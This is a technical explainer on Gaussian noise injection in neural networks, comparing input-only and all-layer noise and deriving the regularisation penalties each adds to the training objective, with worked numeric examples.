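# Gaussian noise on the inputs or on every layer: effects on a neural network's robustness and generalisation

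## What is Gaussian noise injection, and where in a network can it go?

Gaussian noise injection is a training technique that adds random numbers from a Gaussian (normal) distribution to the values passing through a neural network, or multiplies those values by them. It draws new random numbers at every training step. The noise can go into the input data alone, or into the output of every layer as well. People use it mostly to reduce overfitting, and sometimes to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

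A network overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new data. In the early 1990s, Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, trained a network with 44 adjustable weights to tell two classes of points apart from only 44 examples. Its error rate averaged 28.1% over 25 repetitions, compared with 11.6% for the best possible classifier. When they trained the same network on 440 artificial points, made by adding Gaussian noise to the original 44, the error fell to 18.9%.

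Measures of this kind, which keep a flexible model from fitting its training data too closely, are called regularisation. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and regularisation usually adds a penalty to it that grows as the model becomes more complicated or less smooth. The aim is to lower the test loss, which is the same measure of error computed on examples not used in training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding small noise to the inputs acts as such a penalty.

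### The network and the two placements

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Write x for the input, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and set h_0 = x. Each hidden layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights W_k and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function φ, the activation function:

h_k = φ(W_k h_(k−1))

The entries of h_k are the layer's activations. (Real networks usually add a constant to each entry before applying φ; we omit it to make the formulas easier to read.) The last layer, L, has no activation function. In a classifier, its outputs h_L are the logits, one raw score for each class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one.

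As an example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. W_1 has the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1), W_2 has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For x = (1, 1), the hidden activations are (2, 1) and the logits are (4, 3), which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

Input-only noise changes the first step of this computation and leaves the rest alone. With a tilde for values that carry noise, it reads:

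h̃_0 = x + ε_0, then h̃_k = φ(W_k h̃_(k−1)) at each hidden layer

All-layer noise adds a new draw after every hidden layer as well:

h̃_0 = x + ε_0, then h̃_k = φ(W_k h̃_(k−1)) + ε_k at each hidden layer

In both cases the logits are W_L h̃_(L−1), with no further noise added. Each entry of ε_k is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance σ_k², or σ² where every layer has the same variance. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) analyse this set-up in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*.

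Noise added only to the input x still reaches every hidden layer, because each layer computes from the one before it. All-layer noise adds new noise at each layer to the noise carried forward from earlier layers, and the new noise has a different covariance. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014) point out in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* that Gaussian input noise with covariance Σ has covariance W_1 Σ W_1ᵀ when it reaches the first hidden layer, just before φ. In the tiny network, input noise of variance σ² reaches the two hidden units with variances 2σ² and 5σ², and is correlated between them. Noise added directly to the hidden layer has the same variance in both units and no correlation.

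"After every hidden layer" is also ambiguous, because the noise can go before or after the activation function φ. Camuto and colleagues add it after φ. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023), which compares many kinds of training noise, adds it before φ, and Poole and colleagues allow both. Adding small noise before φ has the same effect as multiplying the noise by the slope of φ at that point and adding it after φ. The slope of a ReLU is 1 or 0, so a unit that is well below zero passes on none of the noise. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, has a slope of at most 1/4, so it cuts the variance of small noise at least sixteenfold. This partly explains why Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, found that noise before a sigmoid damaged a network's accuracy less than noise after it.

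### Adding noise and multiplying by it

Multiplicative noise multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1. Write a for an activation just before it receives its noise. Then

a(1 + ε) = a + aε

which is additive noise again, except that its variance is a²σ² where it was σ². Camuto and colleagues use this identity to carry their results for additive noise over to the multiplicative case. In the tiny network, with σ² = 0.01, additive noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on both hidden units. Multiplicative noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the unit whose activation is 2 and 0.1 on the unit whose activation is 1, and a ReLU unit sitting at zero gets none at all. A layer can have both kinds at once: Maksimov and colleagues write the noisy activation as a(1 + ε_M) + ε_A, with separate strengths for the two terms.

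The difference between additive and multiplicative noise matters more inside a network than at its input. If we double every entry of W_1 and halve every entry of W_2, a network with ReLU units still computes the same function. But its hidden activations are twice as large, so additive noise of a fixed variance on the hidden layer disturbs the output only half as much. Multiplicative noise grows with the activations and disturbs the output as much as before. In principle, training under additive hidden noise can therefore reduce the harm from the noise without making the function smoother. Training can't reduce the effect of input noise this way, because no weights come before x.

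### Measuring how fast the output changes

The input Jacobian J_0 is a table of slopes with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. For the tiny network at x = (1, 1), J_0 has the rows (2, 2) and (3, 0), so raising the first input by 0.1 raises the logits by 0.2 and 0.3, from (4, 3) to (4.2, 3.3). The slopes depend on the input. At x = (1, 3) the second hidden unit is at zero, and the rows become (2, 2) and (1, 1). The layer Jacobian J_k contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the activations of layer k, so J_1 here is W_2.

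To compare Jacobians one needs a single number for the size of each. The Frobenius norm, written ‖J‖ here, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

- ‖J_0‖ at x = (1, 1) is √(4 + 4 + 9 + 0) = √17, about 4.12.
- ‖J_0‖ at x = (1, 3) is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10, about 3.16.
- ‖J_1‖ is √(4 + 0 + 1 + 1) = √6, about 2.45.

This norm suits noise because, when small independent noise of variance σ² enters at layer k, the average squared distance that the outputs move is σ²‖J_k‖². With σ² = 0.01 and x = (1, 1), noise on the input gives an average squared movement of 0.17. Noise on the hidden layer adds 0.06, so all-layer noise gives 0.23. All-layer noise therefore disturbs the outputs more than input noise at the same σ². An experiment that holds σ² fixed and switches between the two changes both the total amount of disturbance and its location, and either could cause a difference in the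 results.

### Noise in training and noise in use

Most work on regularisation studies train-only noise, which is applied during training and switched off when the network is used. The aim is to find out whether training with noise produces better weights. The experiments in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (February 2026), for example, multiply values by 1 + κZ during training, where Z is a standard Gaussian random variable, and then measure accuracy on clean test images. This accuracy fell steadily once κ passed a certain value.

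Switching the noise off needs some care, because the later layers have adapted to noisy values. If the noise has mean zero when added, or mean 1 when multiplied in, each activation keeps its average at the point of injection, and Poole and colleagues use only noise of this sort so that they need no correction at test time. (After a nonlinear φ the averages do shift a little, so the noiseless network is only an approximation to the average of the noisy ones.)

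Test-time noise stays on when the network is in use, so the same input can get different answers on different runs. This can be deliberate. Bayesian neural networks use the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty, and they keep noise on during both training and evaluation. Ferianc and colleagues note this difference from their own study, which used noise only in training. In other cases, the noise comes from the hardware and is unavoidable. Maksimov and colleagues, who had analogue devices in mind, trained networks without noise and added it afterwards. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units classified about 94% of handwritten digits correctly without noise, but only 31.6% at the highest level of additive noise. That noise had a standard deviation of about 1.4, on activations that lie between 0 and 1. The experiment measured how much noise a trained network can tolerate. It did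 not test whether training with noise would have helped, so it is not evidence against noise as a regulariser.

Experimenters also use noise to measure a network's noise sensitivity. They add random noise to the test inputs and record how much accuracy falls. The network itself may be deterministic.

### From noisy data to noisy layers

Early work added the noise to the data. Bishop credits Sietsma and Dow with showing experimentally in 1991 that this can improve generalisation, and explains intuitively that noise will "smear out" each data point, making it hard for the network to fit individual points exactly. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, cite many studies that found better generalisation and fault tolerance. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, compared noise on the inputs, the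 outputs, the weights and the weight changes. Input noise helped on both test problems, one regression and one classification. Weight noise helped only on the classification problem, and noise on the outputs or weight changes had almost no effect.

Noise on hidden units is nearly as old. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro (1992) made hidden units misfire at random during training and found that the network's internal representations of different inputs moved further apart. In *Improving the performance of feedforward neural networks by noise injection*, Nait-Charif and Ito (1998) argued that adding noise to hidden units before the activation function is equivalent to training on noisy inputs. In their simulations, networks trained either way generalised almost equally well. But an exact match requires hidden noise with the covariance W_1 Σ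 W_1ᵀ, which independent noise on each unit does not generally have.

Interest in hidden-layer noise revived with dropout, which Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described in *Dropout* (2014). Each time a training example is presented, dropout multiplies each unit by 1 with probability p and by 0 otherwise. At test time it keeps all the units and multiplies the weights by p to compensate. Dropout is multiplicative noise drawn from a Bernoulli distribution instead of a Gaussian. After division by p, the random factor has mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at the common setting p = 0.5. Typical values of p are 0.8 for inputs and between 0.5 and 0.8 for hidden units, so dropout is usually a form of all-layer noise.

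In the same year, Poole and colleagues tried Gaussian noise instead of dropout. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On the 10,000 test images, it made 154 errors without noise, 110 with dropout and 85 with additive Gaussian noise on the inputs and hidden units. They did not include a run with Gaussian noise on the inputs alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from noise on the hidden layers. Camuto and colleagues derived the penalty that all-layer noise adds to the loss and ran some experiments comparing noise on the inputs alone with noise on every layer.

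The best placement for noise is still an open question. Ferianc and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on which sources, types and placements of noise work best, and in June 2026 *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) was still testing noise in one chosen layer at a time. It is also unclear whether noise on every layer does anything that noise on the inputs does not. Input noise already reaches every layer, and if Nait-Charif and Ito were right, adding more in later layers should bring little that a larger σ² on the data would not. Poole and colleagues suspected otherwise. They hypothesised that noise puts a ball of uncertainty around each example's hidden representation, and that training has to push the classes apart until the balls no longer overlap. If so, there may be less pressure to separate the classes in hidden layers without added noise.

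## What does noise on the inputs alone do to the training objective?

With input-only noise, each training step computes the loss at a slightly displaced copy of an example, so over many steps training lowers the average loss over all possible displacements. Bishop showed that for small noise this average is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the slopes of the network's output.

### Averaging the squared error

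Take a network with a single output f(x), a target y and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². A Taylor expansion gives the output at the noisy input:

f(x + ε) = f + Σ_i ε_i ∂f/∂x_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j ε_i ε_j ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j + …

On the right, f and its derivatives are those at the clean input x. Substituting this into the loss, and keeping products of at most two noise terms, gives

½(f − y)² + (f − y) Σ_i ε_i ∂f/∂x_i + ½(Σ_i ε_i ∂f/∂x_i)² + ½(f − y) Σ_i Σ_j ε_i ε_j ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j

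Now average over the noise. Each ε_i averages to zero, so the second term disappears. The product ε_i ε_j averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise, because the noise on different inputs is independent. The double sums collapse into single ones:

average loss ≈ ½(f − y)² + ½σ² [ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)² + (f − y) Σ_i ∂²f/∂x_i² ]

The omitted terms are of order σ⁴. (Bishop's paper prints an extra factor of ½ on the second-derivative sum, and so do Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, who restate the result. The coefficient here agrees with Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*.)

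The two sums come from two effects of the noise on the output. Because f has a slope at x, the noise scatters the output around its average, with a variance of about σ² Σ(∂f/∂x_i)². Because f curves, the noise also shifts the average output away from f(x) by about ½σ² Σ ∂²f/∂x_i², which is upwards if f curves upwards at x. The scatter increases the expected squared error, but the shift can increase or reduce it, depending on whether it moves the average output away from the target or towards it.

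For example, let f(x) = x², with x = 1, y = 1.5 and σ² = 0.01. The slope and the second derivative are both 2, and f − y is −0.5. The formula gives an increase in the loss of 0.005 × (4 − 1) = 0.015, and the exact increase is 0.01515.

### Why the second-derivative term drops out

The slope term is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The second-derivative term is negative whenever the output is too low and curves upwards, or too high and curves downwards, and it falls without limit as that curvature grows. Bishop pointed out that this makes the full formula unsuitable for direct minimisation. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, warn that a network whose predictions are too high or too low on average could end up with very high curvature. Some of this danger comes from cutting the series short. The true average of a squared error cannot fall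 below zero, and the omitted σ⁴ terms include a penalty on squared curvature that limits the effect.

Bishop drops the second-derivative term because it is negligible at the best fit. Examples with the same x may have different targets, and without noise, squared error is lowest when f(x) equals their average, m(x). Small noise moves the best fit away from m(x) by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the targets, the second-derivative term contains the factors σ² and f − m, so at the best fit it is of order σ⁴, while the slope term is of order σ².

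Individual errors f − y can stay large, because only their average at each x has to be small. But the network must be flexible enough to represent m(x), and training must get close to the minimum. Early in training, f may be far from m, so the term can matter. If every input in a finite data set occurs once, m(x) is the label, so the network has to fit its training labels almost exactly, which is how Jacobsen and colleagues state the condition.

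The remaining term is ½σ² Σ(∂f/∂x_i)², or ½σ²‖J_0‖² for a network with several outputs, averaged over the training examples. In the tiny network from the previous section, with σ² = 0.01, it is 0.085 at x = (1, 1) and 0.05 at x = (1, 3).

This is a case of Tikhonov regularisation, which adds squared derivatives of the fitted function to the loss. For one input, Bishop gives the general form as

Σ_r ∫ h_r(x) (dʳf/dxʳ)² dx

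where the weights h_r(x) are never negative. Input noise gives the case with first derivatives only, and its weight is proportional to the density of the data.

The noisy loss and the penalised loss can have different minimisers, although Bishop concluded that they share the same one. A term whose value is negligible at a minimum can still move the minimum if its rate of change there is not negligible. Suppose x is an angle, the data lie evenly around the circle, and the target is sin x. The best fit is exactly e^(−σ²/2) sin x when training with noise on x, and sin x / (1 + σ²) when training with the Tikhonov penalty. At σ² = 0.1 these curves have heights of 0.951 and 0.909, so the penalty flattens the function almost twice as much as the noise does. Restoring the second-derivative term gives a height of 0.95. The Tikhonov penalty therefore produces the right kind of smoothing, but not always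 the right amount. An described the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of standard regularisation.

In practice, input noise and an explicit penalty on the input Jacobian can give similar test errors. Rifai and colleagues trained networks with each method, using noise of standard deviation 0.1. On MNIST, the test error fell from 1.82% to 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with the penalty, so the two methods differed by two images in 10,000. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, it fell from 5.74% to 4.85% with either method. These similar error rates are what one would expect from Bishop's result, though they don't prove that the networks learned the same function.

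### Linear models, where the result is exact

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the noisy error is (w·x − y) + w·ε. The noise part has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖², so

average loss = ½(w·x − y)² + ½σ²‖w‖²

This result needs no Taylor expansion and holds for noise of any size. It is the objective of ridge regression, least squares with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) gives the same penalty summed over n examples, ½σ²n‖w‖². A constant term in the model is not penalised, because it does not multiply the noisy inputs.

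The equality is between averages, but a real training run uses a finite number of noise draws. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied how many draws it takes to approach the average. They used several noisy copies of each example to train a network with a fixed random first layer and trainable output weights. As the number of copies grows without limit, training becomes equivalent to using a modified activation function and a ridge penalty that weights some directions more than others. This holds even when the noise is as large as the inputs. In their simulations, 180 copies per example came close to the limit. The analysis rests on a conjecture that they supported by simulation but did not prove.

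### Classification

For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the same steps lead to a penalty on the slopes of the logits. Write z_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its predicted probability. The penalty is

½σ² Σ_i Σ_c p_c (∂z_c/∂x_i − s_i)², where s_i = Σ_c p_c ∂z_c/∂x_i

This term is the variance of the logit slopes across the classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities and summed over the inputs. A slope that all the logits share adds nothing to it, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The term, which is the input part of the regulariser that Camuto and colleagues derive, is never negative and does not involve the labels. As with squared error, there is also a second-derivative term, which is small once the predicted probabilities match the average labels.

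With two classes, the penalty is ½σ²p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two logits' slopes, where p is the predicted probability of one class. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes confident. Wager and colleagues note that, in logistic regression, noise therefore encourages confident predictions as well as small weights.

In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), with σ² = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0049. Multiplying both logits by five makes every slope five times as steep but lowers the formula's penalty to 0.0042. The true average increase in the loss is then about 0.0056. This gap is consistent with Wager and colleagues' finding that the approximation tends to underestimate the penalty for very confident predictions and overestimate it near p = 0.5. By either figure, the penalty can stay small even when the input Jacobian is much larger, provided the classifier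 is confident at the training points.

### When the small-noise formula fails

The next terms in the expansion are of order σ⁴, and they bring in the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of f. For squared error and Gaussian noise they include

⅛σ⁴ [ 2‖H‖² + (Σ_i ∂²f/∂x_i²)² ]

so input noise also penalises curvature, though weakly when σ is small. In the example with f(x) = x², this term is the missing 0.00015. Rifai and colleagues derived a Hessian penalty of this kind, but with a smaller coefficient. They took the average of ε_i⁴ to be σ⁴, when for a Gaussian it is 3σ⁴, and they left out products between different inputs. Other σ⁴ terms contain third and fourth derivatives and can have either sign.

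Rifai and colleagues added noise to the input of an explicit Jacobian penalty to penalise curvature more strongly. This produces a Hessian penalty of order σ², whose strength the user can adjust. Combining noise with the Jacobian penalty gave their lowest test errors, 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS.

The formula becomes inaccurate when the noise is large enough to move the input to places where the network's slopes are different. At x = (1, 1) in the tiny network, the second hidden unit receives the value 1 before its ReLU, and the input noise gives that value a variance of 5σ². At σ² = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.22, and the noise almost never takes the value below zero. At σ² = 1, the noise switches the unit off in about a third of the draws. The derivatives at x don't reflect this, because a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. In *Noise Injection*, Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron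 (1997) compare Gaussian noise to the diffusion of heat to make the general point that the accuracy of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally.

In a September 2026 experiment, the formula failed at practical noise levels. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* applies Bishop's argument to a diffusion model, adding noise to the input that steers what the model generates. The measured effect stayed flat across an eightfold range of noise strengths, although the penalty should have grown 64-fold.

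Koistinen and Holmstrom showed that, for squared error and a flexible enough network, the best fit at any noise level is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of all the training labels. With Gaussian noise, the weight of each label at a given input is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from that input to the label's training point. When σ is very large, all the labels count equally and the best fit is a constant. When σ is much smaller than the gaps between training points, the nearest training point's label dominates, so the best fit is flat around each training point with steep steps in between.

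The staircase has a tiny Tikhonov penalty despite its steps, because the penalty measures slopes only at the training points. Reed and Marks note that ordinary regularisation usually penalises slopes at every x. Real networks may still become smoother between the points. Reed and Marks deliberately overtrained a network with 671 weights on 31 points, and it formed a very convoluted boundary between the classes. When they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the inputs, the same network formed a much smoother boundary.

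In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) showed how such smoothing can arise in a network with one hidden layer. The hidden units' activation function is the Gaussian cumulative distribution, an S-shaped curve close to the sigmoid. The network's average output under input noise is then exactly the output of a noiseless network in which each hidden unit's weights and threshold are divided by √(1 + σ²‖w‖²). At σ = 0.1, a unit with ‖w‖ = 1 hardly changes, while one with ‖w‖ = 10 loses 29% of its steepness.

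### What the penalty depends on

Noise with the same variance on every input penalises slopes equally in all directions, including those in which real data never vary. Jacobsen and colleagues note that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and that Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to it. When they restricted the noise to directions along the surface, the penalty applied only to slopes in those directions. On strongly curved surfaces, noise that followed the surface gave better generalisation. The effect of the noise also depends on the units of the data. If an input's values become ten times larger and σ stays the same, the noise is a tenth as large relative to those values.

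The average loss under input noise depends on the network only through the function f, so two sets of weights that compute the same function have exactly the same average loss at any σ, however the weights are split among the layers. ReLU networks have many such sets because the rescaling from the previous section also works on one hidden unit at a time, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes.

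Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the tiny network, doubling W_1 and halving W_2 raises that sum from 13 to 29.5 but leaves the input-noise penalty at x = (1, 1) unchanged at 0.085.

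## What does noise on every layer add to the objective?

Noise on every layer keeps the penalty on the slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and adds a similar penalty for each hidden layer on the slopes with respect to its activations. Camuto and colleagues derived the sum of these penalties in 2020 and called it the explicit regulariser, R. It depends only on the weights and the data, so one could compute it and add it to the loss without drawing any noise.

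### How the noise accumulates

Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, define the noise that has accumulated by layer k as the noisy activation minus the clean one:

e_k = h̃_k − h_k

At the input, e_0 is just ε_0. Each later layer receives h_(k−1) + e_(k−1), transforms it and adds a new draw. Write D_k for the layer's own Jacobian, the slopes of h_k with respect to h_(k−1). For small noise,

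e_k ≈ D_k e_(k−1) + ε_k

The last layer adds nothing new, so e_L ≈ D_L e_(L−1). Substituting each line into the next gives the noise on the outputs:

e_L ≈ J_0 ε_0 + J_1 ε_1 + … + J_(L−1) ε_(L−1)

This works because of the chain rule, by which J_k is the product D_L D_(L−1) … D_(k+1). The noise from layer k passes through every layer after k, and J_k is the combined slope of those layers. (The full result of Camuto and colleagues keeps the higher-order terms of each layer's Taylor series as well, but R does not need them.)

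In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), the first logit receives 2 times the noise on each input and 2 times the noise on the first hidden unit, so its variance is 4σ² + 4σ² + 4σ² = 12σ². The variance of the second logit is 11σ². At σ² = 0.01 the two variances add up to 0.23, the total disturbance found earlier for all-layer noise.

### From accumulated noise to a penalty

The loss at the noisy outputs has its own Taylor expansion. Write g and H_L for the gradient and the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

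noisy loss ≈ clean loss + g·e_L + ½ e_Lᵀ H_L e_L

The first-order part of e_L has mean zero, so it drops out of g·e_L on averaging. In the last term, any product of noise from two different layers averages to zero because the draws are independent. The same is true of two different units in one layer. Only the squares remain, and each averages to σ_k². Theorem 1 of Camuto and colleagues states that the average increase in the loss is R plus a remainder, where

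R = ½ E[ Σ_k σ_k² Tr(J_kᵀ H_L J_k) ]

The index k runs from 0 to L − 1, E averages over the training examples, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The k = 0 term is the penalty from input-only noise. For squared error and cross-entropy, no term can be negative, so for any given network and σ², R is at least as large with noise on every layer as with noise on the inputs alone.

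Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, had already derived the same kind of sum for dropout, with each unit's term multiplied by its squared activation. The sum takes the same form for multiplicative Gaussian noise. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which apply the same kind of step repeatedly to a hidden state. The resulting regulariser depends on the Jacobians from one state to the next, the noise levels and the Hessian of the loss.

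R does not include everything of order σ². Curvature shifts the average output, as it does with input noise, so averaging g·e_L leaves a term of the form

½σ_k² Σ_c g_c Σ_i ∂²f_c/∂h_(k,i)²

where f_c is the c-th output and h_(k,i) the i-th activation of layer k. This is the all-layer version of the second-derivative term that Bishop dropped. Camuto and colleagues move it into the remainder, which they describe as consisting of higher-order derivatives. That is accurate, but the term shrinks no faster than R as σ goes to zero. Wei and colleagues drop the matching term for dropout because it can be negative, which makes it less suitable as a regulariser.

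Bishop's justification also applies here. Once the network fits the average labels well, g averages to nearly zero and the term becomes negligible. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds recorded artefacts to brain signals, reduces the effect of input noise to a pure Jacobian penalty if either the network is locally linear in the directions of the noise or the loss gradient is close to zero. Under the second condition, the approximation improves as training converges.

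### Squared error, and a chain of three weights

For the loss ½(f − y)², H_L is the identity matrix and the regulariser becomes

R = ½ E[ Σ_k σ_k² ‖J_k‖² ]

In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), with σ² = 0.01, the input term is 0.085 and the hidden term is 0.03, for a total of 0.115. Multiplicative noise on the hidden layer would raise the hidden term to 0.105, because the unit with activation 2 receives four times the variance and also has the larger effect on the outputs.

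The simplest network with more than one hidden layer is a chain of three weights with one unit per layer and no activation function:

f(x) = w_3 · w_2 · w_1 · x

All-layer noise enters at x, after w_1 and after w_2. The noisy output is

f(x) + w_3 w_2 w_1 ε_0 + w_3 w_2 ε_1 + w_3 ε_2

so J_0 = w_3 w_2 w_1, J_1 = w_3 w_2 and J_2 = w_3. The penalty is

R = ½σ² [ (w_3 w_2 w_1)² + (w_3 w_2)² + w_3² ]

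and it is exact for noise of any size, because the chain is linear. Let all three weights be 1, let E[x²] = 1 and let σ² = 0.1, so that the noise has a tenth of the signal's variance at every point. Input-only noise leaves just the first term, and the penalty is 0.05. With all-layer noise all three terms count, and it is 0.15.

R generally differs from weight decay, but the two coincide when additive Gaussian noise is applied to a network's only hidden layer. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) show in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that this noise is equivalent to penalising the squared output weights, whatever the activation function. The equation above gives the same result, since J_1 is then W_2. In deeper networks the noise passes through further layers, and Qian and colleagues considered the exact penalty too complicated to be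 practical. They instead added up the squared error that each layer's noise causes in the next layer's input. For additive noise, this sum is ordinary weight decay.

In the three-weight chain, the weight decay term is w_1² + w_2² + w_3², while the bracket in R contains products of the weights. Both equal 3 when every weight is 1. If every weight is 2, weight decay gives 12 and R's bracket gives 84. If every weight is ½, they give 0.75 and about 0.33. Qian and colleagues justified the shortcut by assuming that noise fades as it passes through later layers, which in the chain requires weights below 1. *DREG* (2026) also works one layer at a time, but it uses no noise and penalises each layer's weights in combination with the slope of that layer's activation function.

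### Cross-entropy

The penalty at each layer has the same form as for input noise, but with slopes taken with respect to that layer's activations. The same H_L appears in every layer's penalty. For cross-entropy, H_L has p_c(1 − p_c) on its diagonal and −p_c p_d elsewhere, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. These values are all close to zero when the classifier is confident, so confident predictions reduce the penalties for all the layers at once.

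Camuto and colleagues then simplify this by ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H_L. The penalty in their experiments on classifiers is

½ E[ Σ_k σ_k² Σ_i Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c) (∂z_c/∂h_(k,i))² ]

where z_c is the logit of class c. What they leave out is the products of different logits' slopes,

−½ E[ Σ_k σ_k² Σ_i Σ_(c≠d) p_c p_d (∂z_c/∂h_(k,i)) (∂z_d/∂h_(k,i)) ]

These products matter when the logits rise and fall together, because a slope shared by all the logits increases the simplified penalty but not the full one. In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), with σ² = 0.01, the full penalty for all-layer noise is 0.0069 and the simplified one is 0.0226, more than three times as much. The simplified penalty can also be too small. If there are two classes and their logits have equal and opposite slopes, it is half the full penalty.

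To support the simplification, Camuto and colleagues plotted the products of the logits' slopes for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The diagonal entries dominated in the examples they showed, but less so at the input. The simplification is therefore weakest for the k = 0 term, which all-layer and input-only noise share.

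### Why the penalty is heaviest near the output

By the chain rule, the derivative from layer k − 1 to layer k is a factor in each of J_0, J_1, ..., J_(k−1), so it appears in k of the terms of R. With noise only on the inputs, it appears in only one term, whatever k is.

In the three-weight chain with every weight at 1 and σ² = 0.1, the penalty from all-layer noise rises at a rate of 0.1 as w_1 increases, 0.2 for w_2 and 0.3 for w_3. With input-only noise, all three rates are 0.1. A similar pattern holds for any ReLU network without bias terms trained on squared error. Shrinking W_k by 1% lowers terms 0 to k − 1 of R by about 2% each and leaves the later terms unchanged, so shrinking a later layer lowers R at least as much as shrinking an earlier one by the same percentage.

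The advantage of shrinking the last weight rather than the first depends on the sizes of the terms, not only on how many terms each weight appears in. If w_1 is 10 and the other two weights are 1, the three terms in the bracket are 100, 1 and 1. Cutting w_1 by 1% then lowers their sum by about 2, and cutting w_3 by 1% lowers it by about 2.04. The pressure on the two weights is almost the same, even though w_3 appears in all three terms and w_1 in only one.

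Camuto and colleagues looked for this ordering in networks with six layers of 256 ReLU units, trained with and without all-layer noise. For each square weight matrix, they measured the squared norm of the layer's derivative, which is the matrix with the weights of inactive units set to zero. They also measured the trace of the matrix as a rough indicator of how many weights are negative, since negative weights tend to switch off ReLU units. Both measures fell from each layer to the next in the networks trained with noise, but showed no such order in those trained without it. Camuto describes the same pattern in *Explicit Regularisation in GNIs*, with the largest norm in the first hidden layer and a smaller one in each layer after it.

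The norms agree with the theory, but the test could have been stronger. The networks had one input and one output, so the square matrices exclude the last layer, where the penalty should be heaviest. The test also lacked a network with input-only noise, for which R predicts no ordering. The trace is weaker evidence because it sums only 256 of a matrix's 65,536 weights, and renumbering a layer's units changes it without changing the function the network computes.

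The network can reduce the later norms by moving weight to the earlier layers, so an ordering of norms does not by itself mean that the network computes a smoother function. For example, setting the chain's weights to 2, 1 and ½ cuts the penalty from 0.15 to 0.075 but leaves f(x) = x unchanged.

### Why high frequencies cost more

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A wave a·sin(ωx) has the slope aω·cos(ωx), whose average square is a²ω²/2 if the data are spread evenly over whole periods. The penalty on squared slopes therefore grows in proportion to each wave's squared frequency, so doubling the frequency at the same height makes the penalty four times as large.

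Theorem 2 of Camuto and colleagues extends this to functions of several inputs and to unevenly spread data. It expresses the average squared slope as an integral over frequencies, in which the Fourier transform of the data's density mixes neighbouring frequencies. The printed formula has absolute values inside the integral, so the stated equality is in general only an upper bound. Camuto and colleagues apply the theorem to every term of R, treating the part of the network from layer k to the outputs as a function of that layer's activations. This restates the slope penalty in terms of frequencies and does not add a further effect of the noise.

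The restatement shows that the penalty favours functions that vary slowly. Suppose the target is a sum of waves of height 1, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles per unit of x in steps of 5, and the data are evenly spread. Under squared error with the input-noise penalty, the best fit reduces a wave of angular frequency ω to height 1/(1 + σ²ω²). At σ = 0.01, the slowest wave keeps 91% of its height and the fastest keeps 9%. Training with the noise itself reduces the heights to e^(−σ²ω²/2), which is 95% for the slowest wave and 0.7% for the fastest.

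Camuto and colleagues trained their six-layer ReLU networks on a target of this kind, with the same ten frequencies and random phases. They trained them without noise, with noise of variance 0.1 on every layer except the last, and with R in place of the noise, then averaged the spectra of the learned functions over ten runs. The functions learned with noise had weaker high frequencies than those learned without it, and Camuto and colleagues conclude that the noise prevented overfitting.

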